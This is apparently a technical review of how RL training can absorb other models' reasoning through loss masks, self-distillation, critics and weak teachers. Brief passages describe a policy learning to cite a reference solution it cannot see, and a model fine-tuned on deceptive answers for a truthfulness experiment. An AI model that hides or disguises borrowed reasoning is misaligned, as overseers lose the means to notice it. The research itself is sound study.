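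In *SSRL*, the mask improved the scores of both Llama models tested when rewards came from correct answers. No other model had contributed any text, so the mask can't have helped by keeping out another model's reasoning. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the policy learns to copy the "retrieved" information without a mask and writes fuller reasoning with one. Higher accuracy with a mask is therefore not evidence that the mask prevented absorption, because the same gain appears when there is nothing to absorb.

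When rewards were set by vote, three of the four models did better without the mask. Fan and colleagues call the difference slight, which fits the 1.2 points for the smaller Llama model but hardly the 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It isn't clear why the mask helps with one kind of reward and hurts with another. If a developer uses a mask to keep a panel's reasoning out, it may lower accuracy, but that wouldn't by itself be a reason to remove it.

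None of these studies measured absorption or compared the trained policy's reasoning with the style or content of the masked text. Dong and colleagues come closest to naming absorption as a concern, since they mask tool results to keep the policy from being "biased by tool outputs", but they report only the reward. In *Search-R1* and *ZEROSEARCH*, the policies could also search during the final tests, so memorising a fact from a training document would barely have changed their scores. The formula is much better evidence than any of these experiments that a mask stops the policy from learning to predict the panel's text. The experiments provide no evidence either way on the broader claim that a mask keeps the panel's reasoning out.

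### What the mask leaves open

The policy is still trained on its own restatements of what it reads, just as it is when the panel's text is in the prompt. In the example above, the mask removes "Let u = x²" as a target, but the next line, which carries out the substitution, keeps its full weight.

Unlike an attention mask, a loss mask lets the policy read the panel's text, and training improves how it reads that text. Gradients from the later tokens flow back through the network's internal representations of the panel's tokens, changing the weights that process them in whatever way makes the policy's own continuation more successful. An attention mask over the panel's text would prevent this, but it would also make consulting the panel pointless.

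An example from *ZEROSEARCH* shows how a policy could be trained on masked text by copying it into its own output. Asked who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the 14B model wrote a "useful" document that listed Tom Dumoulin second and Geraint Thomas third. Dumoulin did come second, but Thomas won the race. A policy that copied Dumoulin's name into its answer would earn the reward, and every token of the name would be unmasked. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a policy that repeated the whole line in its reasoning would also be reinforced for the mistake about Thomas.

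The source of the masked text also affects the policy's performance. Sun and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B policy with document writers of different sizes, masked every document, and tested every resulting policy with Google. The policy averaged 30.5% when the writer had 3 billion parameters, 33.5% with 7 billion and 34.5% with 14 billion. Training with Google gave 32.8%. Since no document was a target, these differences must have come through the context and the rewards, and needn't reflect any borrowed reasoning. Sun and colleagues argue that larger writers provide better practice because they imitate a search engine better and separate useful from misleading documents more cleanly.

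*SSRL* reports a larger effect of the same kind, which suggests that text excluded from the loss can still strongly affect training. When a frozen copy of the untrained policy supplied the search results instead of the current policy, the average score fell from 35.2% to 21.9% for the smaller Llama model and from 43.1% to 22.4% for the larger one, even though the mask was on throughout.

The formula does limit word-for-word copying. Once a hint is in view, an exact repeat is easy to predict. If the policy gives each repeated token a probability of 95%, the push on its score is only 0.05c. A paraphrase, or a new step that builds on the hint, is harder to predict and gets a larger push. So the mask and the small pushes on verbatim copies protect more against learning the panel's exact wording than against learning its ideas.

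R-Search, another 2025 method for training models to search, has the policy write out the evidence it has found, and training counts those tokens because the policy produced them. This suits a system that should learn to pick out relevant facts, but for a developer trying to keep a panel's reasoning out, it means the panel's material can arrive with a mask of 0 and reappear a few lines later with a mask of 1. Extending the mask to the restatement would work only where the code can recognise it, for instance inside a labelled block. In ordinary reasoning the policy mixes the panel's ideas with its own, so they can't be separated by recording which model produced each token.

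## Can the policy absorb text that it only reads?

Take the sum 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(99·100), with a panel member's attempt pasted below it. The attempt correctly rewrites each term 1/(k(k+1)) as 1/k − 1/(k+1), then slips in the arithmetic. The policy writes two answers:

- Answer A restates the rewriting step, notices that everything cancels except 1 − 1/100, and gives 99/100. It earns a reward of 1.
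- Answer B ignores the attempt, adds the first few terms, sees the total creeping towards 1, and gives 1. It earns 0.

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The panel's tokens are all in the prompt, and none of them is a target. But the update raises the probability of every token in answer A, including the restated step, and lowers the probability of every token in answer B.

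Training on either answer makes the policy more likely to restate the step. We can treat its opening move as a single choice between restating the step, with probability p, and working alone, with probability 1 − p. The reward for answer A raises the log-odds of restating, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1 − p, and the penalty for answer B raises them by p. The total increase is 1 for any p, before the formula divides by group size and answer length.

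Over many answers, the direction depends on whether the panel's text helps. If the policy is right with probability a when it restates the step and with probability b when it works alone, the expected reward is J = pa + (1 − p)b, and

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(a − b)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the slope is 0.175, so restating becomes more common. If the attempt were misleading, a would be smaller than b and the policy would learn to ignore it.

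All of this happens with the attempt in view. The policy answers the plain prompt with the same weights, so the update changes its behaviour there too. For a small learning rate η, the change is roughly

Δ log π(step | plain prompt) ≈ η A g₁ · g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the step's log-probability under the plain prompt and under the prompt with the attempt. If they point in similar directions, the policy becomes more likely to rewrite the terms without any help. If they are perpendicular, nothing carries over. The policy might learn that sums like this call for splitting the fraction, which is useful everywhere. Or it might learn to look for a promising line in the text above and repeat it, which is useless when there is no text above. The formula can't tell these apart.

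### What carries over in ZPPO

The most direct evidence comes from Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization (ZPPO), in which Lee and colleagues put a teacher's solutions in the prompt. They trained four Qwen3.5 policies, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 77,000 questions about images. The teacher was a frozen 27B model from the same family. Each of the 200 training steps used 384 new questions and up to 96 from a replay buffer, which stored questions that the policy had got right less than half the time. For each question, the policy first answered the plain prompt eight times.

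For the hardest questions, the code then built as many as 96 extra prompts per step. These were either two-candidate prompts, with a right solution from the teacher and a wrong one from the policy, or wrong-answers prompts, with only the policy's failed attempts. At most a fifth of the groups in any step had extra text in the prompt. A question left the buffer once the policy solved it in at least half its attempts at the plain prompt, or when newer questions pushed it out.

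Every test used the plain prompt. The table gives average scores on 16 vision-language benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO with replay | With wrong-answers prompts added | With both kinds of prompt (ZPPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.0 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| 2B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| 4B | 66.9 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 70.9 |
| 9B | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 73.0 |

ZPPO gained 9.3 points over the starting model at 0.8B and 2.8 points at 9B. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for a good part of that, since ZPPO's advantage over GRPO with the same replay buffer was 4.8 points at 0.8B and 1.6 at 9B. Extra training doesn't explain the remaining difference, because doubling the number of answers, the passes over the data, or both never raised the smallest policy's GRPO score above 46.0.

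The last two columns differ only in the two-candidate prompts, the only ones that contain a correct solution from the teacher. Those prompts added 4.1 points at 0.8B, 1.9 at 2B, 1.0 at 4B and 0.5 at 9B. The gain shrinks partly because the code can build a two-candidate prompt only when the teacher solves a question that the policy gets wrong, which happens less often with larger policies. The half point at 9B may not mean much, because the confidence intervals that Lee and colleagues give reflect the choice of benchmarks, not the variation between training runs.

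Two further results suggest that the policy absorbs something from the text itself. Of the replayed questions that the 2B policy had failed on every attempt, ZPPO brought 28% up to the halfway mark, against 4% for GRPO with replay. The policy had to reach that mark on plain prompts. It could have memorised some of the answers, since these were training questions, but memorised answers wouldn't raise scores on separate benchmarks. The benefit also grew with the size of the teacher. Averaged over text, vision-language and video tests, the smallest policy gained 4.4 points over its starting scores with a 4B teacher, 5.1 with a 9B teacher and 7.3 with the 27B one. A bigger teacher supplies more and better two-candidate prompts, so this isn't a clean measure of how much reasoning the policy absorbed. But the teacher's ability clearly affects what the policy can do after the teacher's text is gone.

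### The copying audit

To check whether the policy just copies the teacher's solution when the prompt contains one, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to classify 500 answers from the end of training for each of several kinds of prompt. An answer counted as a copy if most of its reasoning came from one candidate with at most light rewording, or if it took a candidate's final answer without deriving it. The audit covers only the 2B policy. In the table, accuracy is measured on prompts with the extra text, at the start and end of training. The last three columns are benchmark scores on plain prompts.

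| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy with text | Copies | Text tests | Vision-language | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO with replay) | – | – | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Right and wrong solutions, unlabelled | 23% → 56% | 14% | 49.1 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| Same, with final answers removed | 22% → 55% | 16% | 48.5 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Same, with teacher and student labelled | 67% → 89% | 79% | 46.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
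| Right solution alone | 88% → 95% | 87% | 46.3 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Final answers alone | 45% → 48% | 0% | 47.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Candidates for some other question | 3% → 17% | 3% | 46.9 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| Full ZPPO, two-candidate prompts | 24% → 53% | 11% | 50.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled solutions is the most informative. Both prompts contain the same two texts, but the labels show at once which one to trust. With labels, the policy copied 79% of the time and ended up worse on plain prompts than a policy that had never seen the teacher's text, while without labels it copied 14% of the time and ended up better than that policy. So a policy that restates a solution because the prompt marks it as reliable seems to learn mainly to restate. This is reassuring about verbatim absorption, and it fits the formula, in which easily predicted tokens get small pushes.

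Removing the final answers from the candidates preserved part of the benefit, while showing only the final answers preserved almost none, so the reasoning was the useful part of the text. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learns from the candidates' reasoning how to solve the question for itself. They consider this a success, but it could also be the leakage that a developer is trying to prevent, because this audit counts an answer as the policy's own even when it reworks the teacher's key idea in new words.

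The row for bare final answers suggests that the audit also misses some borrowing. When the policy saw two answers, one right and one wrong, it scored between 45% and 48%, close to what it would get by choosing between them at random. When it saw answers to a different question, it started at 3%. It must have been using the answers, yet the audit found no copies. The policy probably picked an answer and wrote a derivation that led to it, which the classifier accepted.

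With 500 answers, the margin of error on the 14% rate is about 3 points either way, so the drop to 11% under full ZPPO could easily be chance. The sample also includes wrong answers, which training discourages, so copies could make up a larger share of the rewarded answers. If every copy was correct, that share would be about a fifth under full ZPPO (11 out of 53). The audit covered only answers to prompts that contained the candidates, and nobody checked whether the policy's answers to plain prompts had come to resemble the teacher's.

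### One model with three jobs

The teacher solved questions and condensed every candidate, including the policy's own failed attempts, to at most five lines. It also judged free-form answers that the rule-based check couldn't match.

The condensing matters more for absorption. A wrong-answers prompt contains no solution from the teacher, but all of its reasoning is in the teacher's words, and the teacher has selected which steps to keep. The component comparison therefore isolates the effect of the teacher's correct solutions, not the teacher's whole influence. At 9B, the wrong-answers prompts raised the vision-language average by 1.1 points, more than the correct solutions added. Some of that gain might come from the policy reading failures in a tidy form that it couldn't have produced. A run in which the policy condensed its own attempts would show how much.

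The judging is less of a problem. The judge compares the policy's answer with a known reference answer and marks it right or wrong, and it is instructed not to solve the question itself. GRPO with replay used the same judge, so leniency could explain ZPPO's lead only if it favoured answers in ZPPO's style. Lee and colleagues checked the final scores for this by having seven other models regrade the same responses. On the text benchmarks that used the shared judge, the smallest policy's lead over GRPO with replay stayed between 4.3 and 4.6 points under all eight judges. But they didn't change the judge used during training, so any bias in it may still have affected the rewards.

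### When a copy of the policy reads the text

In self-distillation, the policy never sees the extra text. It answers the plain prompt, and a copy of the policy, which has privileged context such as a worked solution in its own prompt, scores each token. The advantage is often the same difference as in on-policy distillation, with the copy as the teacher:

Δₜ = log π(yₜ | x, r, hₜ) − log π(yₜ | x, hₜ)

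where r is the privileged context. Suppose the policy would open with "Split" 5% of the time, and the copy, which can see a solution that splits the fraction, would do so 60% of the time. If the policy writes that word, its advantage is about +2.5.

This removes the uncertainty about carry-over, because the update acts directly on the plain prompt. It also makes the term "self-distillation" a little misleading. If a stronger model wrote r, the copy's probabilities pass on that model's solution token by token, even though the copy may have the policy's own weights. A developer could truthfully report that no other model scored the policy and that none of the stronger model's tokens were targets, while still distilling that model indirectly.

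Lee and colleagues tried this with the same teacher. They showed one of the teacher's condensed correct solutions to a copy of the policy and trained the policy to match the copy's probabilities, with no outcome reward. After this self-distillation, the 0.8B policy's average on text benchmarks fell from 25.2 to 21.8, whereas adding two-candidate prompts to GRPO with replay had raised it to 31.5. Its score on vision-language tests, which resemble the training questions, barely changed.

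### "The reference solution says"

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, trained an 8B vision-language model by self-distillation, with reasoning traces from a 235B model as the privileged context. The trained policy began to cite a document it couldn't see. In one answer about a sample of prices, it calculated a result, then wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'" and questioned its own result. Such references became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

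Their explanation starts from an identity. The self-distillation loss splits into two parts:

loss = (distance from the copy's average prediction) + I(Yₜ; R | X, hₜ)

The second term is the mutual information between the next token and the privileged context, given the question and the answer so far. It measures how much the copy's next word depends on which solution it sees. Suppose two solutions to a question are equally common, one that splits the fraction and one that uses induction, and the copy opens with the matching word 90% of the time. A policy that can't see the solution does best by giving each word a probability of 50%, which still leaves a loss of 0.53 bits on that token that ordinary learning can't remove.

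Averaged over all solutions, this second term doesn't affect the gradient. But training uses one solution at a time, and each one pulls the policy towards itself. Yang and colleagues argue that these pulls don't fully cancel, and that they dominate once the policy is close to the copy's average. The policy then learns to guess the solution from the question, which amounts to memorising the training data. Their measurements fit this account, since the gap between the policy and the copy stopped shrinking after a few steps but kept shrinking with an ordinary external teacher, which sees only what the policy sees.

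The theory explains memorised solutions better than it explains why the policy uses the phrase "the reference solution". If the copy mentions a reference solution in 5% of its traces whichever solution it sees, its average prediction also mentions one 5% of the time. A policy that matched the average perfectly, which is the ideal in this theory, would do the same. So there are probably two problems here, and fixing one might not help with the other. The policy learns to write as if it had a solution to consult, and it also learns to favour the particular approach in the solution.

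### Remedies for leaks in self-distillation

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, RLSD, in which the outcome reward determines whether each token's probability goes up or down, and the privileged copy affects only the size of the change. RLSD multiplies each token's advantage by a factor that depends on how strongly the copy supports that token. It averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for standard self-distillation and 51.5% before training.

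RLSD still lets some information about the solution through, although Yang and colleagues describe it as structurally immune to leakage. The term I(Yₜ; R | X, hₜ) no longer appears in what the policy is trained to match, and the privileged context can't flip the sign of any token's advantage. But an update is a sum over tokens, and the privileged context still changes the weights of the terms, which changes the direction of the sum.

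It can't be much, given how RLSD was run. Its factor started between 0.9 and 1.1 and moved to exactly 1 over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the last three quarters of the run were ordinary GRPO. RLSD's copy also saw only the final answer, whereas the copy in standard self-distillation saw full reasoning traces from the 235B model. Standard self-distillation also used a learning rate ten times higher. A fair test of the remedy would give both methods the same traces.

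Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of privileged context in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. For medical and scientific questions with no single right answer, they gave a frozen copy of the starting model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response, and instructed it to satisfy the criteria without referring to them. Two of the four policies wrote out their thinking before responding. Rezaei and colleagues warn that, for those models, the copy's thinking text may subtly refer to the rubric despite the instruction. They therefore left the thinking text out of the loss and trained only on the final response, which improved the scores by 2 to 4 points.

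This loss mask covered only tokens the policy had written itself, unlike masks that cover another model's text in a transcript. Its purpose was to keep the copy's evaluation of those tokens out of the update. The result supports the diagnosis only indirectly, because a higher score doesn't measure how many leaks occurred.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much of a context's benefit carries over. Showing the rubric to the untrained models raised their scores by 31 to 46 points. After training, the policies answered new questions from the same two families without a rubric and scored 2.4 to 11.9 points higher than before training. Most of the benefit disappeared, as one would expect when each rubric describes a single question. A solution to a specific problem is probably similar, with some general technique and a lot that applies only to that problem.

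*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) addresses the attachment to a single solution. It divides the solution into short spans, hides several different random selections of them from the copy, and trains the policy towards the average of the resulting predictions. It generally gives less weight to tokens on which those predictions disagree a lot. Over time, it also adjusts which spans it hides, based on how much each one affects the copy's predictions.

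To check the idea, they measured how much the privileged context raised the probability of two correct solutions, one shown to the copy and one not. When the copy was given the full solution, the probability of that solution rose much more than that of the other. Hiding one random selection of spans barely changed this, but averaging several partial views gave the other solution much more support. On three sets of competition problems, MASS beat both standard self-distillation and RLSD for every model tested. With Qwen3-4B, for example, the averages were 67.7% for MASS, 65.3% for RLSD, 62.7% for standard self-distillation and 61.2% before training.

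The average doesn't withhold the solution, however. If each of four views hid half the spans, any given span would still have a 94% chance of being visible in at least one view. All the views come from one solution by one author, so the method spreads that author's influence more thinly without adding anyone else's. The check measures the copy's preferences, not how far the trained policy favours the solution's route.

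### Why the findings differ

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* found no rise in leaking traces on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and calls tools. The four studies mostly measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' result, although it appears to.

| Study | Privileged context | Evidence about leaks |
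|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning traces from a 235B model | References to an unseen solution rose throughout training |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Rubric for each question | Scores rose by 2 to 4 points when thinking text left the loss |
| Liu and colleagues (MASS) | Verified solution, partly hidden | The copy's preference for the visible solution weakened |
| *Privileged Information Distillation* | Material from a stronger agent's runs | No rise in leaking traces on TauBench |

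Only the first and last of these tracked leaks in the policy's own output over time, so the real disagreement is between those two. The most likely explanation is that their tasks differ. In a maths problem, the policy can find out what the reference solution contains only by solving the problem, but a customer-service agent can look up the order, read the rules and ask the customer. After a few tool calls, the agent's transcript contains much of the information in the privileged context, so r adds less information to hₜ and the mutual information shrinks. The policy can then act as the copy does, based on information in its own transcript. Tool calls also leave less room than a long chain of reasoning for remarks about a reference solution.

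Standard self-distillation raises the probability of a token even in a wrong answer if the copy assigns that token a higher probability. A task reward may also help, because it counteracts this effect when the leak leads to failure. Adding a reward doesn't fully solve the problem, though. When Yang and colleagues combined the GRPO loss with the self-distillation loss, the average was 52.9%, only slightly better than self-distillation alone and worse than GRPO alone.

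A third possibility is feedback between the policy and its copy. Yang and colleagues gave the copy the policy's latest weights every ten steps, so a policy that had started to mention reference solutions would soon be supervised by a copy that also mentioned them. Rezaei and colleagues kept their copy frozen, which rules out this feedback, yet they still saw a need to mask the thinking text. In *Privileged Information Distillation*, training was more stable when the penalty used the current student than when it used the fixed base model. Updating the copy may make leaks worse, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause them. Running one method on both maths problems and tool-use tasks, and counting leaks the same way in each, would do more to identify the cause than another remedy would.

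These studies also have a different goal from a developer with a panel. They aim to pass on the solution's reasoning while removing the telltale references to it. A policy that has stopped writing "the reference solution says" may still follow the panel's reasoning closely, and the developer has lost the easiest way to notice. It is safer for a developer who wants to keep that reasoning out not to use the panel's solutions as privileged context at all. Putting them in the policy's own prompt and rewarding only the outcome still lets the policy absorb something from them, as ZPPO's gains show, but the update never pulls the policy's answers to the plain prompt towards the panel's solution token by token.

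## How much does a panel of weaker models rule out?

ZPPO's teacher was much stronger than the policies, so it's not surprising that they picked up some of its reasoning. A developer can try to avoid this by choosing only panel members that are weaker than the policy. Suppose the policy gets 70% of questions right and every panel member gets 50%. A policy that became a perfect copy of a panel member would fall to 50%. If its score rises to 75% instead, the gain apparently must come from something other than imitation alone, such as practice or experience at spotting other models' mistakes.

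This argument assumes that a policy that imitates other models does so on every question. But under an outcome reward, the policy tends to keep only the borrowed reasoning that helps, and a model that is worse overall can still supply a lot of it.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

How much it can supply depends on the definition of "weaker":

- **Weaker on average:** the panel member has lower accuracy over the whole test set.
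- **Weaker in each domain:** it has lower accuracy in algebra, in geometry and in every other category that the developer measures.
- **Dominated:** it is never right on a question that the policy gets wrong.

A panel member that is weaker than the policy on average can still be much better at some problems. Suppose a test is half algebra and half geometry. The policy scores 95% on algebra and 45% on geometry, for an average of 70%, while a panel member scores 35% and 65%, for an average of 50%. The panel member is 20 points weaker on average but 20 points better at geometry. Comparing scores in each domain would catch this, but the same thing can happen within a domain, for instance if the panel member is worse at geometry overall but better at problems about circles.

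Only dominance supports the strong conclusion that the panel had no correct answers to pass on, and dominance is hard to establish. Models sample their answers, so a policy that solves a question half the time will often be wrong when a panel member happens to be right. A stricter test gives the policy 64 attempts at each question and keeps only the questions it never solves. Even then, a question that the policy solves once in 20 attempts on average has about a 4% chance of being kept. If the test keeps 300 questions and a panel member fails them all, its true success rate on such questions could still be as high as 1%.

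Dominance also concerns final answers, not methods. A dominated model might solve an easy question with a neater method than the policy uses, or find the key step of a hard question and then make an arithmetic error.

### How often is a weaker model right where the policy is wrong?

Let a be the policy's accuracy and b the accuracy of each of k panel members. If all their errors are independent, the share of questions that the policy gets wrong and at least one panel member gets right is

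(1 − a)(1 − (1 − b)ᵏ)

If the policy answers 70% of questions correctly, each panel member answers 50% correctly, and their errors are independent, then the policy is wrong and a given member is right on 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of all questions. With three members, the policy is wrong and at least one member is right on 0.3 × 0.875, or 26%. A policy that learned those answers and forgot none of its own would reach 96%, even though every model it learned from scored 50%.

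In practice errors are correlated, because some questions are hard for every model and because models learn from much the same text. If ρ is the correlation between the policy being right and a panel member being right, the share for one member becomes

(1 − a)b − ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the example, the share falls from 15% to 8% at ρ = 0.3 and to 3.5% at ρ = 0.5. It reaches zero, which is dominance, at about ρ = 0.65. Correlation within the panel also lowers the share. If the three members always solve the same questions, the panel does no better than one member, and the 26% drops back to 15%.

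Real models' errors are far from independent. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models side by side, and each solved only about a quarter of the problems the other failed, compared with 65% if their errors had been independent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. Each model still had correct answers that its peer lacked on about 9% of all problems.

A larger group of models can correctly answer most of the questions the best one gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. So at least one of the other 14 models, none of them better on average, was right on about 83% of the questions the best model missed. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but guesses don't seem to have been very scattered,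 since the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A majority vote among the 15 models scored only 84.3%, because the models with the right answer were often outnumbered. This doesn't show that a weak panel's extra knowledge is useless in practice. Reinforcement learning can pick out the one panel member that was right, because its outcome reward uses the correct answer, which a vote lacks.

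Making the panel weaker may not reduce this knowledge as fast as one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree with each other when both are wrong. ρ is a different quantity, because it concerns which questions the models solve, not which wrong answers they give. But if ρ also rises with accuracy, a weaker member could solve more of the questions the policy gets wrong than a stronger member would. With a policy at 70% accuracy, the questions that the member gets right and the policy gets wrong would make up 6% of all questions for a member at 65% with a correlation of 0.6, and 8% for a member at 50% with a correlation of 0.3.

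### Imitating a weaker model can raise a score

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* tested the simplest form of imitation, supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models already trained on maths with reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a set of competition problems, and larger Qwen2.5 models without that training learned to reproduce the solutions. The paper calls this weak-to-strong reasoning (W2SR).

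The cleanest cases have a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and students with 14 and 32 billion. The teacher scored below both untrained students on all five tests, so it was weaker in every domain that the paper measured. Fine-tuning on the solutions with correct final answers raised the 14B student's average from 35.9% to 47.1% and the 32B student's from 38.9% to 50.9%. The teacher itself averaged 30.9%. The students got no reward for being right, yet they ended up 16 and 20 points above the model they had imitated. (The filter did use the correct answers, but without it the students still gained 6.7 and 6.5 points.)

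So the simple argument fails even for pure imitation. The students probably had enough mathematical knowledge already but did not tend to work through problems at length. In one example from the paper, the untrained student answered in 307 tokens and got the problem wrong. The teacher took 1,038 tokens and made a numerical error. After training, the student took 984 tokens, kept the structure of the teacher's reasoning and corrected the error. In another comparison, a 7B maths model scored 71.2% on the MATH test after learning from the 1.5B teacher, and 67.2% after learning from a 32B model that had not been trained to reason at length. The students benefited from the teacher's way of reasoning, which is what a developer worried about leakage wants to keep out.

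Training only on the 1.5B teacher's solutions with wrong answers also raised the 7B maths student's score from 30.7% to 43.8%. Dominance would not have prevented this, because none of those solutions contained a right answer.

That last result calls for caution because the teacher wasn't really weaker than the student. It averaged 30.9% to the student's 30.7% and was clearly ahead on two of the five tests. On one of them, the four-option science test GPQA, the untrained student scored 14.1%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. It was probably failing to state its answer in the expected form, so some of its gain may have come from learning the format. In other runs, the paper's "weak" teachers were far ahead of the students before training. For example, a 7B teacher averaged 50.5%, compared with 35.9% for the 14B student. A developer who picks a panel by parameter count could easily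 end up with members stronger than the policy.

### Transferring what a small model learned

A policy that already reasons at length can lose more by imitating a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, an American maths competition. Their weaker model, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation towards the weaker model lowered the 7B model's score to about 50%, consistent with the simple argument.

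They then tried to transfer only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small model. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further training, which had raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3%. In their method, Direct-OPD, the policy writes an answer, and each token that it considers likely gets the reward

r = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

where both probabilities come from the small model. If training raised a token from 10% to 30%, the reward is about +1.1. If both versions of the small model give a token 60%, the reward is zero, however much the policy disagrees with them. Habits that the small model had all along therefore cancel out. The method also uses a KL anchor.

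The difference works as a reward because of a standard result: when reinforcement learning maximises a reward R with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(R/β), where π₀ is the starting model. The log of the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's is then R/β minus a constant for each question. Comparing the small model before and after training therefore approximately recovers the reward that trained it, but with a value for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

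Direct-OPD raised R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to 63.1%. It raised Qwen3-4B, which was even further ahead of the small model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. Both models also improved on the 2025 competition.

Feng and colleagues argue that the policy isn't imitating the small model. To support this, they measured how much the two models' most likely next tokens overlapped. The overlap rose for R1-Distill-7B, which is from the same family as the small model, but stayed lower for the Qwen3 policies, which still improved. This is good evidence that the Qwen3 policies didn't adopt the small model's word choices.

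This doesn't show that the small model's reasoning was kept out. In another check, a trained Qwen3-1.7B's token preferences had shifted towards those that reinforcement learning had encouraged in the small model. Training covered only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, yet the shift continued to around the 16,000th. The trained model had absorbed what the small model learned entirely through the reward, since none of the small model's tokens were training targets. A developer who wants to keep other models' reasoning out should count that as leakage.

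### Weaker critics

A critic seems to have less opportunity to pass on its reasoning, because it comments on the policy's answer instead of writing a solution. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called on-policy critique distillation (OPCD). The policy writes eight answers to each question, a weaker model criticises each one, and the policy revises it. The code keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant. Training then uses self-distillation, with the critique as the privileged context.

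With Phi-4-mini-instruct as the critic, the larger Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions. The result on science questions is much less convincing. On a test of only 121 questions, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 38.2%, peaked at 42.7% in the sixth of ten epochs and finished at 39.3%.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the critics. The filter used the correct answers, so it supplied information that the critics may not have had. Revision may also help by itself. Before any training, Phi-4's score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 72.1% when it revised its answers using the weak model's critiques. The score still reached 68.3% when the experimenters chose, where possible, critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. A run in which the policy criticised its own answers would help separate the critic's contribution from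 the benefit of a second attempt.

The table lists the main results from these three studies. A dash means the comparison didn't include the weaker model's score on that test.

| Method | Weaker model | Policy | Test | Weaker model's score | Policy before | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2SR, correct solutions only | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to reason | Qwen2.5-14B | Average of five tests | 30.9 | 35.9 | 47.1 |
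| W2SR, correct solutions only | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to reason | Qwen2.5-32B | Average of five tests | 30.9 | 38.9 | 50.9 |
| Direct-OPD | JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2024 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Direct-OPD | JustRL-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| OPCD | Phi-4-mini-instruct, fine-tuned | Phi-4 | IFEval | – | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| OPCD | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 121 GPQA questions | – | 38.2 | 42.7 at best, 39.3 at the end |

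### Weak models as a contrast

A weaker model can also help identify what the policy should avoid. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier checkpoint of the policy for this. It mixes the checkpoint's raw token scores with the policy's and trains the mixture to predict the correct token. Suppose the policy gives the correct token 99% and a tempting wrong one 1%, while the checkpoint gives them 60% and 40%. Mixing the scores equally gives 92% and 8%. The update is halved because the policy is only half of the mixture, but the push against the wrong token is still nearly four times as large as it would be without the checkpoint. This brings in no outside reasoning, because the checkpoint is an earlier version of the policy and the policy is never trained to match its predictions.

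Preference training offers something similar, since it uses the difference between two answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that this training can improve a model even when the preferred answer is weak. But DPO, the preference method described earlier, trains on the text of that answer. If a panel member wrote it, the model can pick up that member's style along with the intended difference.

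### A tiny model that scores without judging

The best example of a weak model helping a strong one without being imitated is probably peer prediction, a technique from economics for getting honest reports when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate small model measures how well each answer helps to predict the others. The score of answer s for helping to predict answer t is

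log P(answer t | answer s) − log P(answer t)

and an answer's total is the sum over all the answers it could help to predict. The idea is that an honest, informative answer contains facts that other answers also reflect, so reading it should make them less surprising. The small model never has to know which answer is right.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four clones of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from 85 fields. SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers. Preference training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. This worked better than having a model rate the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion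 parameters.

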